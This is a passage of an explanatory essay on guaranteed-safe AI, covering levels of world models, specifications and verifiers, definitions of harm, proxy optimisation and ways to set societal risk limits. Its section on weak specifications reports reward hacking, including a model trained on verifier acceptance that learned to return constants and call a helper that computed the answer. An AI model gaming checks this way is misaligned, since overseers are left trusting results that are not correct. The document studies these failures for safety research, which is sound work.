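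Even a perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough to determine whether a new molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of the human cells it meets. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people would have to infer such facts from observation and allow for the uncertainty. A level 4 model of anything involving living things would therefore depend on data. One reader of the reply, who had attended the workshop where participants drafted the 2024 paper, rejected the claim that sound approximations could be both feasible and informative. Another, also doubtful, asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology.

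### Why the top level has no world model

A proof at level 4 can still fail in practice if the physics or the measurements are wrong. At level 5 the specification has to hold in every possible world, so the proof needs no assumptions about the surroundings. In the paper's notation, this is like a world model W that allows every distribution over the next state after every action. Level 0, like level 5, does without a world model, but the system's safety then depends on assumptions that nobody has written down.

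This limits what anyone can prove. The claim "Nobody falls ill from the water" is false in some possible world however well the controller works, such as one where somebody poisons the pipes. In practice, level 5 is for claims about the system's own outputs, such as the limit on the chlorine dose, and even these claims assume that the hardware runs the code correctly.

### Specifications

An important step on the scale for specifications is from natural language that an AI system interprets to formal logic with learned predicates. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a thing, such as "is a pedestrian".

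In the natural-language version, people write a rule such as "a car must give way to pedestrians at crossings", and an AI system reads it together with a description of a journey and decides whether the car complied. Nobody can prove how the system will judge a case it has not seen. It might decide that a cyclist pushing a bicycle is not a pedestrian, or that slowing down counts as giving way. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises a similar problem with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. People can read the principles, but it is not entirely clear how they affect the model's behaviour.

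In the formal version, the rule might be "At every moment, if an object is a pedestrian and is on the crossing, the car is behind the line." The positions of the car and the object are measurements, and logic defines "if" and "at every moment". Only "is a pedestrian" comes from a trained network. A verifier can prove that the car stops for everything the network labels a pedestrian, and engineers know which part to test. The proof does not cover people the network fails to recognise as pedestrians, such as someone in a wheelchair.

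Designers can sometimes remove the learned predicate. Seshia and colleagues proposed a rule that the car keep a minimum distance from every object. This rule protects the wheelchair user without having to classify anyone as a pedestrian, but it would also make the car stop for a plastic bag.

### Verifiers

The top three levels for verifiers involve mathematical statements about how well the verifier covers the possible cases. Suppose the plant's world model contains 10,000 rainfall patterns and the controller fails in exactly one. A program picks patterns at random and simulates the controller in each.

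- **Level 8, asymptotic coverage.** Every pattern has some chance of being picked, so a program that ran forever would eventually reach the bad one. If nobody knows how small that chance is, a week of clean results yields no figure for the remaining risk.
- **Level 9, a finite-time bound.** If each pattern is equally likely to come up, the chance of still having missed the bad one after 30,000 simulations is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. After 69,000 simulations it is about 0.1%.
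- **Level 10, a sound bound.** The limit is certain to hold within the world model. Here the program could simply go through all 10,000 patterns in order. Where there are infinitely many, it can work through ranges of patterns, as branch-and-bound methods do.

A sound bound can be a bound on a probability. For example, the proof about the pump with a backup showed that the station's probability of failing within 100 steps is at most about 0.002. That bound is certain within the model, although the station may still fail. At level 9, by contrast, the bound itself might be wrong because the simulations happened to miss something.

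For anyone deciding whether to switch a system on, the step from level 8 to level 9 may matter more than the step from 9 to 10. Extra computing time can make the remaining doubt at level 9 very small, at least in a case like this one, but at level 8 nobody knows how much computing time is enough.

### Code translation and driving

Dalrymple and colleagues include code translation and autonomous driving among their examples. Suppose an AI system translates an old program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and a car drives itself through a town. The definitions apply to these two cases roughly as follows.

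| Component | Code translation | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 5: the claim covers every input, so nobody has to model where inputs come from | Mixed: well-understood mechanics for braking, and much rougher models of traffic and people |
| Specification | Formal logic: both programs give the same output for the same input | Formal logic for speed and distance, with learned predicates for things like pedestrians |
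| Verifier | Level 10, if someone finds a proof of equivalence | Level 10 for simple rules about braking; level 9 at best where engineers rely on random simulation |

The translation does well on all three scales, but the specification is the weakest part of this design, even though it consists entirely of formal logic. If the old program has a security flaw, an equivalent translation has it too. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications for software may cover both what it is meant to do and the absence of such flaws. The engineers could require the same output on every input that the old program handles properly, and no memory errors on any input. They would then have to define "properly", and no proof would reveal a mistake in that definition.

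In the car, the weakest part is probably the model of other people. Suppose a proof limits the risk of a collision to one in a million per trip, but that model is wrong on one trip in 1,000. The proof doesn't cover those trips, so the overall risk could be as high as about one in 1,000. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would barely change this figure, while halving the model's error rate would roughly halve it.

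The paper gives a simple way to allow for such errors. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 at the pumping station, this comes to about 0.905 over 100 steps. Adding the 0.002 risk that the proof itself allows brings the total to nearly 0.1, about 50 times what the proof alone suggests. (The formula needs ε to be the chance of a new error given that none has happened yet. If ε is only the average chance in each step, errors could fall in different runs, and the safe figure is 1 − nε, or 0.9.)

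### Mixing levels in one system

The car can combine levels because people understand some parts of its surroundings better than others. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to use stronger models for engineered parts and weaker ones for social life. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence.

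They suggest using nondeterminism for people instead, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. The car from the earlier braking example, travelling at 10 metres a second, stops in 2.5 seconds. If the model's only limit on pedestrians is a top speed of 3 metres a second, anyone within 7.5 metres of the car's path could step into it before the car stops. On most town streets someone is always that close. If the car travels at 3 metres a second, it stops in 1.1 seconds and the distance is only 3.3 metres, so the proof might succeed for a car that drives at little more than walking pace.

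For the vehicle to go faster, the designers would have to assume more, for example that people on the pavement won't suddenly run into the road. This is usually true, but the guarantee would then depend on how strangers behave. The designers could keep the broad model for children near a school and use the narrower one on a main road, with a monitor to detect which situation the vehicle is in. The guarantee would then also depend on the monitor, which might be its weakest part.

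### Problems with the scales

The levels give only an order, so level 4 is not twice as safe as level 2, and no calculation turns a level into a probability of failure. People also can't compare or average levels across scales, so the numbers alone don't show whether a design with a level 3 world model and a level 10 verifier is safer than one with a level 4 world model and a level 9 verifier.

The steps between levels also differ greatly in the work they require. For a small water plant, moving from level 2 to level 3 might take a few experts several months. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would mean deriving the plant's behaviour from fundamental physics. To reach level 5, the designers would drop the model altogether and prove something else.

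A higher level can therefore mean a less useful guarantee. The level 5 limit on the chlorine dose does not make the water safe to drink. A guarantee about the chlorine left in the water needs a model of the river, perhaps at level 3, but that guarantee would be more useful to the town.

The verifier levels also don't reflect how much time a proof covers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only as long as a simpler backup could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier has to check only about two steps ahead. A proof of this could reach level 10, and so could a proof that covers a whole year. The system may well be safe for as long as it runs, but this depends on repeating the check in time and on the backup, and the level doesn't account for either.

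Dalrymple and colleagues apply their definitions inconsistently. They say that engineers who build world models by hand would produce a level 4 or 5 model, and mention controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. They add that scientists commonly use hand-made models, such as epidemic simulators. But level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, and level 5 has no world model. An epidemic simulator that experts wrote and checked by hand fits the definition of level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling a system's sensors at level 5, although a model of a sensor is a world model. In both places, they seem to have used the top levels to mean "very rigorous".

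Another difficulty is that the scales rank approaches on the condition that someone implements them successfully, so the ranking does not reflect how likely success is. A level 4 model of a city ranks above a level 3 model even if nobody can build the level 4 model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that kinds of proof differ in how tractable they are as well as in how much assurance they give. An engineer choosing between approaches has to weigh both.

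## What can be specified, and how an incomplete specification is gamed

A verifier can only check written requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, robots and medical devices. Specifications become harder to write as AI systems take on more general work. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, designers would need a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict the advice's effects. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but beliefs are difficult to extract from a black-box model.

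### Five kinds of property

Temporal logic is a formal language for claims about events over time. In the table below, G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment" and U means "until". The water level in the tank is h metres, and the chlorine concentration at the outlet is c milligrams per litre.

| Kind of property | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a set of states | G (h < 10) | The water never reaches 10 metres |
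| Reach a goal while avoiding them | (h < 10) U (h = 0) | The tank empties at some point, and the water does not reach 10 metres before then |
| Probability limit | P≤0.00001 [F≤1 year (c < 1 or c > 3)] | The chance that chlorine leaves its range within a year is at most one in 100,000 |
| Limit relative to doing nothing | P(flood with the controller) − P(flood with no action) ≤ 0.001 | The controller adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a flood |
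| Comparison of several runs | For all runs r and r′: if river(r) = river(r′), then dose(r) = dose(r′) | The same river conditions always lead to the same doses, whatever else differs |

The probability limit uses the notation of probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the languages Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 programme thesis for ARIA, gives a limit relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification. Logicians call the last kind a hyperproperty. It concerns the relation between runs, so no single run can break it.

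A relative limit is useful when much of the risk does not come from the AI system. Suppose the chance of a flood is between 1% and 20% a year even if nobody touches the valves, and the controller adds 0.05 percentage points in every case. The controller cannot meet an absolute limit of 1%, but it meets the relative one. The verifier has to compare the controller with doing nothing under the same weather. If it compared the controller's worst case, 20.05%, with the best case for doing nothing, it would wrongly find an increase of about 19 points. Designers also have to define "doing nothing", which is easy for a valve and much harder for a car at speed.

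### What a reward function cannot express

Much AI safety research describes desired behaviour with a reward function, which gives a system points at each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as one kind of safety specification, but say that rewards typically cannot express counterfactual questions, hyperproperties or properties in probabilistic temporal logic.

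Rewards can express the simpler properties. For "never overflow", designers can deduct a point for an overflow. If some policy never overflows, the top-scoring policies are exactly those that never do. For "empty the tank without overflowing", designers can give one point if the tank empties within the day without having overflowed, provided that the state records whether it has.

A reward function cannot always express a limit on probability. Suppose the limit on floods is 1%, and one controller never causes a flood while another causes one 2% of the time. An operator who tosses a coin at the start to choose between them gets a risk of 1%, which is acceptable. A reward function values the coin toss at the average of the two controllers' values. If it treats every acceptable policy as equally good, the safe controller and the coin toss have the same value, so the risky controller must have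 that value too. No reward function can therefore give its top score to exactly the policies that meet this limit. Designers can still set a ceiling on the expected penalty and accept any policy that stays within it, but then the ceiling determines which policies are acceptable, and the system is no longer maximising a reward.

The same argument applies to hyperproperties. A controller that always adds 2 milligrams of chlorine gives the same dose whenever the river is the same, and so does one that always adds 2.5, but a controller that tosses a coin to choose between them does not. The value of the coin-tossing controller is the average of their values, so no reward function can rank both fixed-dose controllers at the top and the coin-tossing one below them.

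Counterfactual questions depend on events that did not happen. Suppose 10 in 100 patients die without a drug, and 10 in 100 die with it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save ten people and kill ten others. The number of deaths is the same either way, so a reward function that counts deaths cannot distinguish the two cases. A limit on overall risk relative to doing nothing would also allow the drug in both cases. A specification that forbids the second case has to define what it means to harm a particular person.

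### A definition of harm

The appendix to the 2024 paper takes its definition from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. (Halpern co-wrote both papers.) It requires a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that say how each depends on others. An analyst can set one variable to a new value, leave everything upstream alone and recalculate everything downstream. The definition adds a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An action harms someone if it leads to an outcome o such that

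u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′),

where o′ is the outcome that some alternative action would have produced. The person must end up below the default, and another action must have been better for them.

Suppose a patient has a mild illness, with a utility of 0.7 if it is left untreated and 1 if a drug cures it. A doctor prescribes the drug, and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient at 0.2. If the default is 0.7, the prescription harmed the patient, even if the doctor made no mistake, because 0.2 is below the default and not prescribing would have led to 0.7. If one patient in 10,000 has the reaction, the chance of harm is 0.0001 per prescription, and a specification could limit that chance. Now suppose the drug brings the patient to 0.8, and a better drug would have achieved 1. The doctor failed to provide a benefit but did no harm, because the patient is above the default.

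Whether an outcome counts as harm can depend on the default it is compared with. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Suppose this outcome has a utility of 0.1 and surgery would have led to 0.8. The family takes 0.8 as the default, because a human would probably have found the tumour, and concludes that the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies that the system is the best policy available, so the default should be the 0.1 that this patient could expect under it. The outcome is not below that default, so by the hospital's standard the system did no harm.

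Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility in choosing the default a strength, because it shows exactly where the two sides disagree. But a verifier needs a single default in advance, and whoever chooses it has a lot of influence over what counts as harm. Nothing can ever count as harm if the default is 0, while a default of 1 makes it harmful to keep a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend.

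Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the alternatives in the model. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is about to hit a stationary one and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its driver, Bob. The collision would have had a utility of 0, the injury has 0.5, and escaping unhurt has 1, which is also the default. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the swerve does not count as harm under the test in the 2024 appendix, because Bob would have been worse off without it. The original definition allows an analyst to hold some facts fixed, such as the fact that Bob never hit the stationary car. On that assumption, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the car harmed him. Doing nothing would have harmed him too, so a rule against all harm would leave the car with no permitted action.

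Beckers and colleagues therefore add the notion of strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have been worse. A rule against strict harm permits steering into the fence unless the car could have done better. Bob says that it could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares the chosen action with a default action instead of using a default utility. It argues that in some cases, such as one where harms and benefits cancel out, every choice of default utility gives a counterintuitive result. Beckers and colleagues object that using a default action handles the case of the allergic patient badly. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the prescription is both the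 chosen action and the default, so the definition implies no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call their own version a starting point, and admit that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

### Specifications that a system can finish

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to have a maximum value, so that a system can satisfy it completely and then has nothing further to optimise. If operators asked for as much clean water as possible, a controller could always improve its score by supplying more, so taking over land, electricity and other people's water could help it score higher. If they asked for 100 litres a second instead, taking over more resources would not improve its score once the flow reached 100.

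Giving a score a maximum is not enough if no policy can reach that maximum. For example, a score of w/(w + 1) for w million litres of water is always below 1, but another litre always increases it. If the operators accept any score of at least 0.9, the controller can stop at 9 million litres. Probabilities of success have the same problem, so Dalrymple's earlier architecture capped them at a level such as 98%.

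An end point removes the incentive to keep going but does not determine how the system gets there, so the specification still has to rule out harmful methods.

### Goodhart's law and two theorems

Designers who cannot define what they want often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but spun in circles collecting power-ups. It also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such failures to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives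 for a worker whose actions they cannot fully observe.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a proxy omits some of what the designers value. In their example, the designers of a recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities. Attention is limited, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

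Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the service starts as in the first row.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Some optimisation | 5.7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so the designers may conclude that the proxy works. With further optimisation, the service sacrifices diversity and well-being entirely, and its users are worse off than at the start.

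Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the condition under which the true utility eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one common way to meet this condition. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that the attributes compete for resources, and that the system pushes the proxy as high as possible. A specification with an end point breaks the last assumption, so the theorem does not apply to a controller that stops at 100 litres a second.

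Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe whatever path the optimisation takes. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, so that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, and the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner.

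This second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the owner's true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. For a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although finding it requires knowing the true reward.

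The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is an elaborate policy that training would be unlikely to find, and that scores badly on the proxy but would be very good for people. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. They also assume a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

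Learning the reward from people's behaviour may not prevent omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several reward functions equally well, even in unlimited quantities. For example, an operator who always keeps chlorine at 2 milligrams may think that 2 is ideal, or may consider anything from 1 to 3 acceptable. The difference matters only when chlorine runs short, and the records may contain no shortage. Learning methods are also sensitive to assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences, and the learned reward is usually unreadable. Skalse and colleagues recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. This suits guaranteed-safe AI, in which a verifier can check the policy against a separate specification.

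### When every clause holds

Suppose the water plant's specification requires the tank never to overflow, the chlorine to stay between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre, the pressure to stay above 2 bar and the electricity to cost no more than £500 a day. Electricity is cheapest at night, so the controller fills the tank overnight. In a dry August it draws 110 litres a second from a river that carries 120, leaving only 10 to flow past the intake, and the fish downstream die.

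The world model may predict all of this correctly. The proof is still valid, because no clause mentions the river below the intake. (An AI system might also exploit errors in the world model, which is a separate problem.) The operators could add a clause requiring at least 60 litres a second to stay in the river. The controller might then make up the shortfall from a borehole, and nearby wells could run dry.

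### AI systems that write or exploit weak specifications

Language models now write code, specifications and proofs together, and researchers have begun to measure how much the specifications require. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, using Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote 1,640 solutions to short programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when a program finishes. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in the specification. For most of the programs, the verifier had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the program gives the right answer.

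These figures show that "99% verified" can mean very little. They are little evidence of how well Claude can write specifications, because the examples in the prompt also had no postconditions and left the expected answers to be tested when the program ran. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

Their own method rejects any program whose postconditions make no such reference. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of exercises and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Assuming the tests and tools were correct, these programs probably failed because their specifications did not capture the task. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program meant to find the largest number in a list, where the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list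 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

Training can reward a model for exploiting gaps in a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model rewarded when the Dafny verifier accepted its code. The model learned to return constants where the specification was too weak to rule them out. In one task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier worked correctly in these cases.

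Specifications for larger systems are harder still. *Specula* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents can write formal models that reproduce known bugs in five real systems. But it reports that they struggle to find invariants, the properties that should always hold, and often use textbook ones even where a program deliberately departs from them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) provides 581 tasks that test whether agents can turn informal programming problems into faithful specifications. It argues that this translation becomes the bottleneck as agents get better at code and proofs.

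Human experts miss gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every shared element.

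### Possible remedies

Designers can require a conservative property, meaning one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and its proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But nobody has a complete list of the unmentioned attributes. A rule that the water plant must leave its surroundings entirely unchanged would not need such a list, but it would forbid the plant to take any water. The operators would therefore have to list the permitted effects. They could make mistakes in that list too, though forgetting a permission would usually make the controller less useful rather than more dangerous.

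Suppose three teams write separate specifications for the same AI system, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it only 0.8% of the time. If the teams share a textbook and half of one team's oversights are common to all three, they all overlook it at least 10% of the time. Three language models with similar training have the same problem of shared oversights. Different specifications may also conflict, so that no policy satisfies them all. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules by priority.

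**Quantilizers.** Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative to maximising a reward. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the tenth of people's ordinary plans that the proxy ranks highest. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, at most one in 1,000 of that top tenth can be, even if it contains every disastrous plan. This bound is useful only if ordinary plans are rarely disastrous and some of them are good enough for the job.

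**AI critics.** Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. They do not test the idea, but Lahiri reports encouraging results from related methods. One automated method changes correct outputs into wrong ones and checks whether the specification rejects them. It exposed the empty-list problem and, across the whole evaluation, found five errors that human reviewers had missed. Another tool, TiCoder, finds inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs, and the user picks the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programs, where a user can quickly recognise the right output. For a power grid or a river, people may not know the right output even if a critic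 finds a useful test case.

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Ammann expects AI systems to do more of the proving, leaving people mainly to examine specifications and assumptions. The ARIA programme therefore funds research on tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The experts who approved the empty-list specification could probably have rejected it at once if someone had shown them the empty list.

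Audits also need to continue after deployment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep improving their situation with an incomplete proxy if they regularly update it to cover what matters most to them at the time. Their proof requires that the system not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for people to respond. A monthly review is too slow if the water controller can dry out the river overnight.

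## Who sets the acceptable risk: combining stakeholders' preferences

A town can add a clause about the river once someone notices that the fish are dying, but it is harder to settle a specification that everyone understands but not everyone accepts. The water plant's chlorine limit, which allows at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of leaving the set range, is a value judgement even if every engineer agrees with the calculations. The verifier takes as given someone's decisions that bad water counts as a harm, that one in 100,000 is rare enough, and that customers should bear the remaining risk instead of paying for another backup.

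In their definition of guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

### Societal risk curves

A societal risk curve can express such criteria by showing how often accidents of a given size or larger are allowed to happen. Regulators usually measure size by the number of deaths, N, and plot the yearly frequency, F, against it.

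The Netherlands long used such a curve as a guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. For N of ten or more, accidents that killed N or more people were to happen at most 0.001/N² times a year. The limit fell by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, so it allowed ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years.

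The square in the formula expresses a particular dislike of large disasters. For example, one controller for a chemical site might cause an accident with ten deaths eight times in a million years, while another causes an accident with 1,000 deaths five times in a billion years. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would choose the second, which kills 16 times fewer people on average, but only the first passes the Dutch test.

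Countries also draw the line in different places. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 per year. The Dutch formula gives one in 2.5 million for the same accident, which is 500 times stricter. (The two figures do different jobs, because British operators must also reduce risks below the limit as far as is reasonably practicable.)

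A verifier could treat a curve as a list of probability limits, one for each number of deaths. The curve doesn't limit how unevenly the risk is spread, so a plant could meet it while exposing a single street to nearly all of the danger. Dutch rules therefore also limit the yearly risk of death to one in a million for a person living at any one spot near the site.

AI has no accepted curve of this kind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of an agreed risk tolerance has let AI developers claim their systems are safe based on thresholds that are speculative or impossible to verify.

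### ARIA's call to social scientists

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4m to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. It wanted ways for people to deliberate about specifications, methods for eliciting societal risk curves, and bargaining rules for when stakeholders' goals cannot be reconciled. It also asked how organisations that develop guaranteed-safe AI should govern themselves, and how society could share the gains fairly. The results had to be usable, for example as a mathematical theory that AI systems could train against or as a decision procedure that a company could write into its bylaws.

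ARIA chose six teams, which work on law-following AI, formal models of society, governance of AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification, combining safety preferences, and deliberation about specifications.

### One dam and three ceilings

A small bargaining problem shows how the choice of rule can affect a specification. An AI system will run a dam, and its specification must set a maximum water level between 40 and 50 metres. Farmers want a high limit so they have more water for irrigation, while people who live below the dam want a low one so the reservoir can absorb a flood.

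Let x be 0 for a ceiling of 40 metres and 1 for a ceiling of 50. The farmers' gain over the present arrangement is x. The residents' gain is 1 − x², because each extra metre reduces their protection more than the one before. If the talks fail, the old controller stays and neither side gains anything.

| Rule | What it requires | x | Ceiling | Farmers' gain | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
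| Largest total | x + (1 − x²) is as large as possible | 0.5 | 45.0 m | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nash | x(1 − x²) is as large as possible | 0.577 | 45.8 m | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each side gets the same share of the most it could gain, so x = 1 − x² | 0.618 | 46.2 m | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The largest total occurs where 1 − 2x = 0, and the largest product where 1 − 3x² = 0.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up gains. If a group and all its members follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Equal weights require a further assumption, that a unit of gain means the same to both sides. If the farmers' gain counted double, the total would be 2x + 1 − x², which is largest at x = 1, so the ceiling would rise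 to 50 metres and the residents would gain nothing.

John Nash's rule doesn't have this problem, because doubling one side's figures doubles every product and leaves the best x unchanged. Nash proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- **Symmetry:** sides in identical positions get the same.
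- **Independence of units:** the outcome does not depend on how either side scales its gains.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the rule did not choose leaves the outcome unchanged.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the axiom about removed options. If engineers rule out ceilings above 48 metres, Nash's ceiling stays at 45.8 metres. But the farmers' best possible gain drops to 0.8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now requires x/0.8 = 1 − x², and its ceiling falls from 46.2 to 45.5 metres. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with monotonicity, which Nash's rule can violate. Under monotonicity, if new options let one side gain more whatever the other side demands, that side must not end up worse off.

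A verifier can check that the level never exceeds 45.0 metres as easily as it can check a limit of 45.8 or 46.2 metres. The theorems show which axioms lead to which limit, but people still have to choose among the axioms, and both sides can work out in advance which choice favours them.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the farmers could gain 0.3 on their own by digging wells, Nash's rule would maximise (x − 0.3)(1 − x²) and raise the ceiling to 46.9 metres. Both rules favour the side that needs the agreement less, which may be realistic but is hard to defend as a way to set safety limits.

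Negotiators rarely know each other's gains this precisely, and Ammann lists bargaining with partial information as one of the programme's open problems. For example, Nash's rule gives 45.8 metres if the residents' gain is 1 − x² and 46.3 metres if it is 1 − x³. The lower figure is more cautious about floods but leaves the farmers worse off.

### Voting on what to rule out

A specification only has to exclude unacceptable plans, not pick the best one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), funded by ARIA, studies how a group can decide which options to exclude. Each person says how much they value every option and which options they would accept. The group can then refuse an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

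If 100 people vote on ten candidate specifications for the dam, and the 30 who live below it reject all ten while the other 70 accept them all, a majority vote would pass all ten. Under a proportional veto, 30% of the people can block an option if they all reject it and all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. If the 30 residents agree on which options are worst, they can therefore block the two they like least.

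Dong and colleagues favour a version that uses the ratio of objectors to people who accept the option. Here the ratio is 30/70, or about 0.43, so the residents can block their worst four. If more people reject an option than accept it, the ratio exceeds 1 and the option always fails. The rule thus protects minorities while requiring majority support.

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five collections of preferences, covering subjects such as AI-generated answers to ethical questions and priorities for kidney transplants. Majority approval passed options that a proportional veto would have blocked in 50 of 319 sets of AI answers and 37 of 60 kidney cases. In all 60 kidney cases, the proportional veto used by itself passed an option that fewer than half of the people accepted. Both problems appear common, although the kidney cases all come from one survey and people were not asked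 to set a risk limit in any of the collections.

The veto covers only a share of the options on the list, so whoever writes the list can weaken the veto by adding options. If someone adds ten specifications that the residents find even worse than the original ten, the residents can block at most eight of the 20 under the version that Dong and colleagues favour. They would use all eight vetoes on the new specifications and could no longer block any of the original ten. One defence is to measure shares of all the policies a system could follow, as *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) does for people with different reward functions. Nobody writes that list by hand, but the designers of the world model still determine which policies the model can distinguish.

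### Cycles, false reports and changes of mind

Three villages of equal size want different things from the dam. The first ranks safe homes first, then a healthy river, then cheap water. The second ranks the river first, then water, then homes. The third ranks water first, then homes, then the river. Two of the three villages prefer homes to the river, two prefer the river to water, and two prefer water to homes, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

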